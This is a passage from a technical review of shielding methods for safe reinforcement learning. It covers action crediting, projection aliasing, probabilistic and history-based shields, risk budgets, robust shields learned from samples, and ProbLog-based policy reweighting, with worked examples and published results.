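Suppose the car proposes accelerating, the shield brakes instead, and the car receives a reward of 1. Training could credit the reward to accelerating or to braking. It could also credit accelerating but subtract a penalty because the shield overrode it.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action, since braking earned the reward. This suits off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action and can learn from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that their data come from the current policy. For these algorithms, Krasowski and colleagues recommend crediting the proposed action, preferably with a penalty.

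Their 2022 experiments tested these choices on a simulated drone that had to hover in place, averaging results over five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Crediting the proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, perhaps because replacement changes the action more and so produces data the policy was less likely to generate itself.

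Penalties do not always help. In the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the only shielded agent to find the optimal path submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalties. It did better partly because it could update its estimates for up to four actions in a single step.

### How projection can stop learning

Projection maps many proposed actions to the same safe action. In the skidding example, the car executes (2, 1) whether the policy proposes (2.5, 2), (3, 3) or (4, 5), because all three lie on one line perpendicular to the boundary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

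Projection causes trouble for actor-critic algorithms, in which one network, the critic, estimates the value of each action and another, the actor, adjusts the policy to raise that value. Suppose the best action is (1.5, 0), which is gentle acceleration straight ahead, and the actor proposes (3, 3). To improve, the actor has to move back along the line towards (2, 1) and then past it. But every unsafe proposal on that line is projected to (2, 1), so a perfect critic gives them all the same value. The actor therefore gets no signal to move, and the car keeps executing (2, 1).

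Some methods make the projection part of the policy and differentiate through it, so the critic only evaluates safe actions, but this does not solve the problem. For the skidding rule, the derivative of the projection at an unsafe proposal is the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2). Multiplying it by the direction (1, 2) gives zero, so the gradient towards the best action vanishes. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that this kind of projection can leave optimisation stuck indefinitely.

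Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value, so the difficulty is in learning an optimal policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the policy. In that arrangement, the gradient is always zero in the perpendicular direction. A critic that takes unsafe proposals as input is usually imperfect, and its errors may leave a nonzero gradient in that direction.

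*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs that stopped completely on CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. In one of them, the shield mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimates then varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

The usual remedy is a penalty of w‖a − â‖², where w sets its strength. With w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for proposing (3, 3) and 0.125 for proposing (2.5, 2), so training again pushes the actor towards the safe set. In the CartPole experiments, no run stalled when the agent received such a penalty and the critic evaluated the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues found that projection inside the policy could match or outperform projection in the environment when both had suitable remedies. They also cite drone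 experiments by Bejarano and colleagues (2025), which confirmed on real hardware that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant penalties or none.

### How the three methods compare

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on the hovering drone and a pendulum, using the same safe set for each. None of the shielded agents violated the safety rule, while the unshielded ones did so even after training converged. On the drone, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking.

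They advise against projection unless a suitable set of constraints already exists. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the shield needed a fallback. Projected actions also lie on the edge of the safe set, which often left very few safe actions at the next step. Replacement was the easiest to implement for continuous actions. With a failsafe controller, it needs only one safe action, whereas a mask over discrete actions has to check each one.

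The result for masking depends partly on how they extended it to continuous actions. Their version scales the whole action range down to the safe range, so if actions run from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.5 to 0.5, a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.4. Both ranges must be boxes with the same centre, which may exclude many safe actions. Other studies they review found different orderings. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in a driving task. The evidence does not support a general ranking, but masking is a natural choice when the agent has a short list of separate actions and the training algorithm accepts a mask.

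### What happens when the shield is removed

A policy trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. If training credits the outcome to the proposed action, with no penalty when the shield replaces it, an optimal policy can propose "accelerate" because the shield always turns it into braking. Training with masking provides no data on what forbidden actions do. In the mismatch example, the unshielded policy ends up choosing the forbidden action almost every time.

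Huang and Ontañón tested what happened when they removed the mask after training. On the smallest map, the average score fell from 40 to 33.5, and on the largest it fell to 17.4. In games of at most 200 steps, the agents on the largest map tried to select an invalid unit about 150 times. They still did better than most agents trained with penalties, so they had learned something useful about the task, but they had not learned to avoid invalid actions.

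Penalising interventions can make a policy less dependent on its shield, and the intervention rate gives some indication of how dependent it still is. But a low rate does not prove safety. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even a penalised agent may keep unsafe actions in its final policy, so they require the shield to stay on after training. Oh and colleagues' optimality result also applies only to a policy that runs with the shield it was trained with.

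## Shields that keep the probability of harm below a limit

An absolute shield treats a one-in-a-million event the same as a likely one, so it can block almost everything an agent might do. Suppose a drone may hit a building if its position sensor fails. In the safety game, the environment can make the sensor fail at any moment, so the winning region contains no state in which the drone is near a building. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model without failures is overly optimistic, but a shield that assumes constant failure is too pessimistic to be useful.

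In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, an agent that maximised only reward fell into the pit in 12.5 per cent of runs. The absolute shield allowed 2 per cent of the agent's actions.

A probabilistic shield is designed to keep the chance of harm below a limit the designer chooses, using the MDP's transition probabilities. This is hard because the shield checks one action at a time, while the chance of harm depends on everything the policy might do during the run.

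### Computing the least possible risk

How risky an action is depends on what the agent does next. Probabilistic shields therefore usually calculate the least achievable probability of harm, which is the chance of reaching a bad state if the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible. Write mₕ(s) for this probability from state s within h steps. It is 1 in every bad state, and m₀(s) = 0 in every other state. For the rest,

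mₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) mₕ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′,

mₕ(s) = the smallest mₕ(s, a) over all actions a.

The shield solves these equations by dynamic programming, starting with one step, then using those answers to solve for two steps, and so on up to h.

In a variation of the cliff example, the car slides one extra unit on 1 per cent of the steps in which it moves. It is at distance 4 with speed 2 and holds its speed. With probability 0.99 it reaches distance 2, where braking is safe even if it slides. With probability 0.01 it slides to distance 1, where it falls only if it slides again while braking. The lowest possible risk from holding speed is therefore 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The absolute shield blocked this action, but a shield with a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows it. If the car holds its speed at distance 3, one slide is enough to send it over the edge, so the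 risk is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, which is above the limit.

The designer also has to choose the shield's horizon, which is how far ahead it calculates the probability of harm. An event with a probability of 0.1 per cent at each step has a 63 per cent chance of happening within 1,000 steps and is almost certain to happen eventually. If no action can avoid that risk, every action exceeds the limit when the horizon is unlimited. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

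A shield can be useless if its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, is too short. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that chose between two roads and then followed its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, and the other offered a higher reward but carried a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, no runs were unsafe. In a second environment, where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 125 cut unsafe runs from 47.1 to 2.7 per cent, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 5.2.

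An unlimited horizon works well where the agent can stay safe indefinitely, as the car can by stopping. The shield then needs the limit of mₕ(s) as h grows. Repeating the equations approaches this limit from below, so stopping the iteration early underestimates the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this by using interval iteration, which approaches the limit from both sides and so also gives an upper bound.

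### Threshold shields and delta-shields

The simplest probabilistic shield compares each action's least risk with a fixed limit ε. This threshold shield allows action a in state s if

mₕ(s, a) ≤ ε.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this rule, and the designer can make the shield stricter by lowering ε.

An allowed action can still lead to a state where every action exceeds the risk limit. With a limit of 0.05, the shield lets the car hold its speed at distance 3. If the car then slides, it reaches the edge at speed 2, where every action has a risk of 1. The shield needs a fallback for such states. Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose risk is within a small margin κ of the lowest available risk.

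Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compared each action with the safest alternative instead. Their delta-shield has a parameter δ between 0 and 1 and allows an action if

δ · m(s, a) ≤ m(s).

With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 2 per cent, the shield allows an action with a risk of 3 per cent and blocks one with a risk of 5 per cent. Setting δ to 1 allows only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 allows every action. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

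However, δ does not correspond to any particular limit on harm. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the safest action has a risk of 10 per cent. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, so it allows an action with 15 per cent, which breaks the limit immediately. If some action has no risk, the shield is too strict, because twice zero is zero and it blocks every action with any risk, however far below the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that both errors can occur for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1. They also test an additive version, which uses the difference between the risks instead of their ratio.

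### How small risks add up

A threshold shield has a different flaw, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates with a four-step example. Suppose that at each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The designer wants the total probability of harm to be at most 0.1.

At the first step, the shield allows B because the agent could choose A from then on, keeping the total risk at 0.1. If the agent takes B and comes to no harm, the shield repeats the calculation at the next step and allows B again, and so on for all four steps. A policy that always takes B avoids harm with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so about 34 per cent of its runs end in harm, when the designer wanted at most 10 per cent.

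The review acknowledges and accepts this flaw. A shield that remembered earlier risks would block B after its first use, even if the agent came through unharmed and was in the same position as one that had chosen A. The review describes such shields as conservative and hard to compute. It also rejects banning B in every state, because the same approach would sometimes leave no allowed action in other MDPs. Accepting the flaw makes sense if the designer only needs an acceptable way forward from each state. But to limit how often runs end in harm, a shield has to count the risks that the agent took and survived.

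### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues therefore define a shield as a function of the whole history. Its inputs are the states and actions so far, the probabilities from which the agent drew each action, and the probabilities the policy proposes for the next action. It either accepts the proposed probabilities or replaces them. The earlier probabilities matter because a policy that chooses B half the time takes half as much risk as one that always chooses it, even if both happen to choose B in a particular run.

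Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if every policy, once shielded, keeps the total probability of harm within the limit. They call it fully permissive if it never changes a policy that already stays within the limit. The absolute shield has both properties when the limit is zero. But they prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both, even with perfect memory and unlimited computing time.

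The proof is short, and it works as follows with a limit of 0.1. Wind sends a drone along a left or a right route with equal probability. Each route has a shortcut with a 20 per cent risk of a crash and a detour with no risk. Consider three policies:

- "Left only" takes the shortcut on the left route and the detour on the right. Its total risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it is safe.
- "Right only" does the reverse and is equally safe.
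- "Both" takes whichever shortcut it comes to. Its total risk is 0.2, so it is unsafe.

Suppose the drone is on the left route and the policy proposes the shortcut. The shield cannot distinguish "left only" from "both", because the two policies differ only on the right route. A fully permissive shield must let "left only" take the shortcut, so it also lets "both" take it. On the right route, it must likewise allow the shortcut because of "right only". The policy "both" therefore passes unchanged, and the shield is unsafe.

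A limit on the probability of harm is difficult to enforce because that probability depends on all the runs a policy might produce, and the shield has access to only one of them. Having only one run is not a problem for absolute safety, because a policy is absolutely safe exactly when each of its possible runs is safe.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield cannot observe what a policy would do elsewhere, it has to make an assumption. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It adds up the extra risk that the policy has taken along the actual history:

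incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) × [m(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ)].

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, Pr(hₖ) is its probability given the policy's choices, and dₖ is the set of action probabilities the policy uses at that step. The difference in brackets is how much riskier this choice is than the safest one. The shield accepts the proposal if the sum is no greater than the limit minus m(s₀), the least risk from the starting state.

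In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1, which uses up the whole allowance. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. But on either of the drone's routes, the shortcut adds only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the shield accepts it. The optimistic shield is fully permissive, but it is safe only in the weak sense that, for any single run, some safe policy could have made the same choices.

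The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It adds up how much safer the policy has been than the worst policy, and allows risky actions once this sum is large enough to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. In the four-step example, the worst policy has a risk of 0.344, so the agent must first remove 0.244 of it. Choosing A three times removes this amount, so the shield allows B at the last step. In the drone example, it blocks both shortcuts. This shield is always safe, and it intervenes only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far.

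Between these extremes, a shield can fix in advance which risks to allow. A shield that allows the left shortcut and blocks the right one is safe, and so is one that does the reverse. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, because they can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. A shield can also split the allowed risk between the two shortcuts, for example by accepting any policy that takes each at most half the time.

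The table shows what happens when a policy proposes the risky action at every opportunity and the limit is 0.1.

| Shield | Four steps | Two routes | Always safe? | Fully permissive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Never takes B, 0% | No shortcut, 0% | Yes | No |
| Threshold | Takes B four times, 34% | No shortcut, 0% | No | No |
| Delta (δ above 0) | Never takes B, 0% | No shortcut, 0% | No | No |
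| Optimistic | Takes B once, 10% | Both shortcuts, 20% | No | Yes |
| Pessimistic | Takes B at the last step, 10% | No shortcut, 0% | Yes | No |
| Saturated (favouring the left) | Takes B once, 10% | Left shortcut, 10% | Yes | No |

A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one. Heck and colleagues instead build shields that approach saturation step by step. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of an agent's behaviour. For each recorded history and choice, they check whether the shield could permit it without letting any policy exceed the limit. If so, they add it to the shield permanently. The order matters, because permitting a useless risk early may prevent the shield from permitting a useful one later.

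The shield can also start allowing more actions while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it started from the strict version and updated during a flight, it would add the left shortcut on the left route and the right shortcut on the right route. Each update would look safe on its own, but together they would again allow the policy "both", which has a risk of 20 per cent.

### How the history-based shields performed

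Heck and colleagues tested these shields in the corridor, a power management task and two drone delivery tasks, the larger with about 87,000 states. The table gives their results for an agent that ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2 on the probability of harm. Each cell shows the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed, followed by the resulting probability of harm. The offline shield learned from a log of a million steps, and the online shield grew between episodes.

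| Task | Risk without shield | Absolute | Additive delta | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2%, 0 | 74%, 0.125 | 94%, 0.125 | 97%, 0.125 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77%, 0 | 100%, 0.479 | 87%, 0.062 | 91%, 0.097 |
| Small drone task | 0.240 | 21%, 0 | 100%, 0.240 | 54%, 0.160 | 66%, 0.200 |
| Large drone task | 0.912 | 16%, 0 | 92%, 0.139 | 73%, 0.197 | 74%, 0.200 |

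The additive delta-shield did well in the large drone task but let the risk exceed the limit in two others, where it blocked almost nothing. In every task, the safest action carried no risk, so the original delta-shield was as strict as the absolute one. The pessimistic shield was hardly more useful. The optimistic shield let the risk in the large drone task reach 0.586, nearly three times the limit.

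The constructed shields need data that resemble what the agent will do. For an agent that acted at random in the small drone task, even a million logged steps brought no measurable gain over the absolute shield, probably because random behaviour rarely repeats the same history. A version that used only the current state allowed 81 per cent of this agent's actions, compared with 72 per cent, and stayed within the limit. In most other tasks, it was stricter than the version that used history.

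Memory makes these shields slower, but they are still fast enough for many uses. In episodes of 50 steps, the online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second, compared with over 2,000 for the absolute shield. With 200 steps, the slowest case averaged under 4 milliseconds per decision, including the simulation. Memory use stayed below 500 megabytes.

### Carrying a risk budget

Another solution is to make the policy say in advance where it will take its risks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this by adding a number q to the state, which serves as a risk budget. At the start, q equals the limit p. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a new budget q(s′) to every state that might come next, subject to two conditions:

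Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every s′.

The first means that the average of the new budgets cannot exceed the current budget. The second means that each state's budget must at least cover its unavoidable risk. A bad state has m(s′) = 1, so its budget must always be 1.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. Taking B leads to harm with probability 0.1, which uses the whole budget (0.1 × 1). If no harm occurs, the agent must then choose A until the end. If it takes A first instead, it keeps the full 0.1 for later.

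The drone can give the left route a budget of 0.2 and the right route nothing, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. It may then take the shortcut on the left but not on the right. It could also give each route 0.1 and take the shortcut on either route half the time. Dividing the budget avoids the problem behind the impossibility proof, because the policy commits in advance to a limit for each route, and the shield no longer needs information about what the policy would have done on the other one.

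Under the two conditions, the expected budget never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most p. The budget is 1 when harm has occurred and never negative otherwise, so the probability of harm cannot exceed the expected budget. Any policy that obeys the conditions, even an untrained one in its first episode, therefore keeps its total risk within p.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the least risks m(s) are exact, the best policy the restriction allows in the enlarged MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. If the risks are slightly overestimated, its reward approaches that of the best safe policy as the estimates improve, provided that some policy has a total risk strictly below p. The policy needs only the current state and budget as input, because the budget contains the relevant part of the history.

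The shielded agents were trained with PPO in six environments, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, and stayed within the limit throughout training in all of them. In the four grid worlds with a maximum reward of 1, they earned that reward or came very close. Two widely used methods that constrain the expected cost, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. However, the budgets make the agent's choices more complicated, and the shielded agents learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. They were much slower in two worlds where the agent had to find a safe way round lava.

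This approach requires known safety dynamics, meaning the exact probabilities of all transitions that affect safety. The rest of the environment can remain unknown. In one version of Pac-Man, the shield's model had to include the movements of the player and the ghost but could leave out the coins. The model still had more than 100,000 states.

### When the probabilities come from samples

In most applications, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Estimating them by trying each action many times and using the observed frequencies can make a risky action look safe. If an agent has taken an action 100 times without a crash, the estimated crash probability is zero, and the shield treats the action as perfectly safe.

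*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each probability a range, calculated from counts with the standard Clopper-Pearson method. After 100 trials without a crash, the 95 per cent range for the probability of a crash is 0 to 3.6 per cent, and after 1,000 such trials it is 0 to 0.37 per cent.

All the ranges in the model have to be right at the same time. If the model has 1,000 transitions and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence in the whole model, each range can have at most a 0.00005 probability of being wrong. A thousand trials without a crash then give a range of 0 to about 1 per cent for the probability of a crash.

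This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The model is approximate because it contains ranges instead of exact values, and it is only probably correct because the sampling may have been unlucky. The confidence level is separate from the limit on harm. With a confidence of 95 per cent and a limit of 1 per cent, the samples have at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a shield that keeps the risk of harm at or below 1 per cent. In the remaining cases, the shield may allow any amount of risk. Running the same faulty shield more times does not correct the error, because every run relies on the same mistaken ranges.

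The shield then calculates the least risk as before, but for each action it assumes the probabilities within the ranges that make the risk highest. Likewise, the average of the new risk budgets must stay at or below the current budget for every choice of probabilities within the ranges.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this robust shield is sound, meaning that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk within the limit in the real environment. They also prove that it is close to optimal, because for any policy that is safe under all probabilities in the ranges, the shield allows one that earns nearly as much reward. The shield may still block a policy that is safe in the real environment but unsafe under some probabilities in the ranges. Any reward lost this way shrinks towards zero as more samples narrow the ranges.

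Sampling alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, since it may just be very rare. The designer therefore has to know which transitions exist, or at least a minimum probability for any that do. For example, if every transition has a probability of at least 1 per cent, and the lower ends of the observed ranges add up to more than 99 per cent, there can be no unseen transition.

In experiments with three kinds of environment, the robust shields met the safety requirement at every sample size for which they existed. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, a small sample left the ranges so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case, so no shield existed. Shields based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit with small and medium samples. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, too few to tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of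 3 per cent, so the proof is better evidence for the robust shields than the measurements are.

### Learning from old records or during training

The robust shield's samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state. A hospital or a power plant may only have records of what earlier operators did. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such a fixed dataset. They also give each transition probability a range, whose half-width is

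η = √(ln(2/τ) / 2N),

where N is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state and τ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. Four times as much data halves the range.

Their shield is a threshold shield that uses worst-case risks. They prove that, with high confidence, each allowed action leaves the agent a way to continue within the limit. The guarantee doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so repeated risks can still add up, as in the four-step example. It also assumes every state has an acceptable action.

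They combined the shield with algorithms that improve on the policy that produced the data. One of these, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever the data is too sparse to justify a change. Copying is dangerous if the old policy was unsafe, so they shielded that policy too. In four benchmarks with 1,000 repetitions each, the shield generally helped most when there was little data. In a Pac-Man world with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded results were better than the average unshielded result at every dataset size. In a frozen lake world with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

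Brorholt and colleagues train an agent that has neither a simulator for every state nor old records. The agent learns the probabilities during training, and they recompute the shield from the latest probability ranges every 1,000 episodes. At first, the shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one, and if it blocked both, the agent would never find out which were dangerous. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action in 5 per cent of steps, which causes some harm during training.

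In the gravity environment, 99.2 per cent of an unshielded agent's final runs were unsafe. With a limit of 5 per cent, the learned shield reduced this to about 4 per cent, and a shield that knew the true probabilities reduced it to 4.5 per cent. However, the learned shield's average reward was 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the other shield.

The results were worse in a task where an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. About 8 per cent of final runs were unsafe, above the 5 per cent limit. The shield mostly relied on its fallback because it rarely found an action that met the limit. The shield's caution also contributed by keeping the agent on a mediocre route it had found early. The agent used this route often, so the ranges along it narrowed and made it look safer than less familiar alternatives. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised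 the share of unsafe runs to 12.9 per cent.

Continuous positions and speeds add another difficulty, because an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) assume that the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action, so data from one state also provide information about others. They can then estimate the states in a given region from which the agent can probably stay in the region for N steps. Their confidence guarantee applies to a region chosen independently of the data, so it needs a further check if the shield uses the same data to search for the region and to update itself repeatedly.

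## Reweighting a policy with probabilistic logic rules

The shields in the previous section need the probability of every transition that affects safety, either known in advance or estimated from many samples. Yang and colleagues built a shield that needs only a handful of rules about the present situation and an estimate of how likely each relevant fact is. It makes safer actions more likely and riskier ones less likely, without having to divide actions into allowed and forbidden ones, so an agent may still do something dangerous, but less often.

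### A program in three parts

The shield is written in ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to logical statements. For the car from the first section, the program amounts to this:

```
0.1::do(nothing); 0.5::do(accelerate); 0.1::do(brake);
    0.1::do(left); 0.2::do(right).

0.8::obstacle(front).  0.2::obstacle(left).  0.5::obstacle(right).

0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), do(accelerate).
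crash :- obstacle(left), do(left).
crash :- obstacle(right), do(right).
safe :- \+ crash.
```

The first statement is the policy. The semicolons mean that exactly one of the five actions happens, with the probabilities shown. In ProbLog, such a set of exclusive choices is called an annotated disjunction.

The next line contains the uncertain facts about the current state, which a neural network estimates from the camera image. They leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as how far the car has driven. ProbLog assumes that the facts are independent. That could be wrong here, since one long lorry might be both in front and on the right, but it makes no difference in this example because each rule involves only one obstacle.

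The rest is the safety knowledge. The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "\\+" means "not". Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, and turning into one always does. The rules stay the same throughout training, while the policy and the facts get new probabilities at every step.

### From possible worlds to a new policy

A possible world is one complete way for the uncertain parts of the program to turn out. The car takes one of five actions, each of the three obstacles is there or not, and the 0.9 in the first crash rule acts like one more fact that may be true or false. That makes 5 × 2³ × 2 = 80 worlds. The probability of a world w is

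P(w) = Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ),

where i runs over the facts that are true in w and j over those that are false, and the chosen action contributes its probability under the policy. Take the world in which the car accelerates, there are obstacles in front and on the right but not on the left, and the crash rule applies. Its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144.

The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. For the worlds in which the car accelerates and stays safe, this sum is 0.14. The car accelerates with probability 0.5, so the probability that it stays safe given that it accelerates is 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28. A shorter calculation, 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, gives the same answer.

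The shield then applies this rule to every action:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s).

Here π is the original policy, π⁺ is the shielded policy, and P(safe | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) is the original policy's average safety. In the example, this average is 0.52.

| Action | Old probability | P(safe given action) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
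| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The new probability of each action is its probability given that the step turns out safe. One could get the same result by drawing an action and a set of obstacles at random, discarding the draw if it ends in a crash, and repeating until a draw is safe.

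The probability of accelerating falls from 0.50 to 0.27, and the policy's safety rises from 0.52 to about 0.68. However, accelerating is still the most likely action, and the car still has about a one in three chance of crashing.

If every action is certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the rule sets the probabilities of the unsafe ones to zero and rescales the rest, which is the same as masking. The two methods differ when the facts are uncertain, because a shield that only accepts or rejects actions has to round each obstacle to present or absent. In Yang and colleagues' example of a grid world with fires, a 40 per cent chance of fire in the next cell rounds to no fire, so the shield treats moving there as safe. Reweighting would multiply that move's probability by 0.6 before rescaling.

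Even so, a rejecting shield is safer than reweighting in some states. For the car above, a rejecting shield that rounded 0.5 down would block only accelerating, and the policy's safety would be 0.76, compared with 0.68 under reweighting. If the shield rounded 0.5 up, it would also block steering right, and the policy's safety would be 0.93.

### Why reweighting never lowers safety

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. Draw an action from the original policy and let X be its probability of being safe under the rules. The original policy's safety is the average E[X]. The shield multiplies each action's probability by X / E[X], so the new policy's safety is E[X²] / E[X]. Since a variance is never negative, E[X²] ≥ E[X]², and therefore

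E[X²] / E[X] ≥ E[X].

The difference between the two sides is Var(X) / E[X], which in the example is 0.083 / 0.52 = 0.16. So the shield helps most when the policy spreads its probability over actions of very different safety. If every action has a 90 per cent chance of causing a crash, the variance is zero and the policy doesn't change. The policy also changes little if it already puts nearly all its probability on a dangerous action. If the car accelerates with probability 0.99 and otherwise brakes, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating only to about 0.97, and safety rises from 0.29 to 0.31.

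This guarantee is much weaker than those in earlier sections. An absolute shield rules out harm, and shields with risk budgets keep the risk of harm below a chosen limit, but this one only guarantees that the agent is no less safe than it would be without the shield. If every action the policy might take is certain to cause harm, P(safe | s) is zero and the formula is undefined, so the designer needs a fallback.

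The guarantee also covers only as many steps as the rules do. In the cliff example, a car at distance 5 with speed 4 can't avoid falling, but no action takes it over the edge in the next step. A one-step rule therefore gives every action a safety of 1, and the shield leaves the policy unchanged.

A one-step shield can even increase the total risk. Suppose a car takes the left or the right road with equal probability. The left road carries a 20 per cent risk of an immediate crash. The right road has no immediate risk but leads to a dead end, where the car is certain to crash. The shield raises the probability of going right from 0.5 to 0.56, which raises the overall probability of a crash from 60 to 64 per cent.

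Rules can describe several future steps, but the computation needed for inference grows quickly. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) replaces the one-step probability with the chance of staying safe for a bounded number of steps if a backup policy takes over after the action. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, reweight whole sequences of actions instead.

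Finally, "safe" means safe according to the rules as written. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), a plain-language account by Yang, uses the same car, policy and obstacles but assumes that turning into an obstacle causes a crash only 40 per cent of the time. The original policy's safety is then 0.592 instead of 0.52, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.24 instead of 0.27. The proof holds for both programs but doesn't show which describes the road correctly.

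### Training through the shield

The reweighting formula is differentiable, so a training algorithm can follow the gradient of the shielded policy instead of the original one. This avoids the mismatch described earlier, in which the shielded policy acts but training updates the unshielded one. Yang and colleagues call their method the probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG). It moves the network's parameters in the direction

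E[Σₜ (Gₜ ∇ log π⁺(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe | sₜ))],

where Gₜ is an estimate of the return and P_π⁺(safe | sₜ) is the safety of the shielded policy. (The paper prints a minus sign before α, but with a minus sign this update would make the policy less safe.)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient applied to π⁺, and it makes actions with high returns more likely. The second part is a safety penalty from the loss −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is zero for a completely safe policy and grows without limit as the policy's safety approaches zero. In the car example the loss is −log 0.68, or about 0.39. The designer sets the weight α.

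The penalty is necessary because a network can learn to cancel the shield. If softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities, multiplying an action's probability by P(safe | s, a) is the same as adding log P(safe | s, a) to its score. For accelerating, this lowers the score by 1.27. If accelerating earns enough reward, training can raise its score by 1.27 or more. A mask subtracts an effectively infinite amount, which training cannot offset. So whenever the facts are uncertain and every action keeps some chance of being safe, reweighting alone puts no lasting limit on how risky the policy can become.

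The penalty also trains the network on actions the agent didn't take, because the program calculates the safety of every action at every step. In the example, the penalty's gradient lowers the scores for accelerating and steering right and raises the other three, regardless of which action the car chose.

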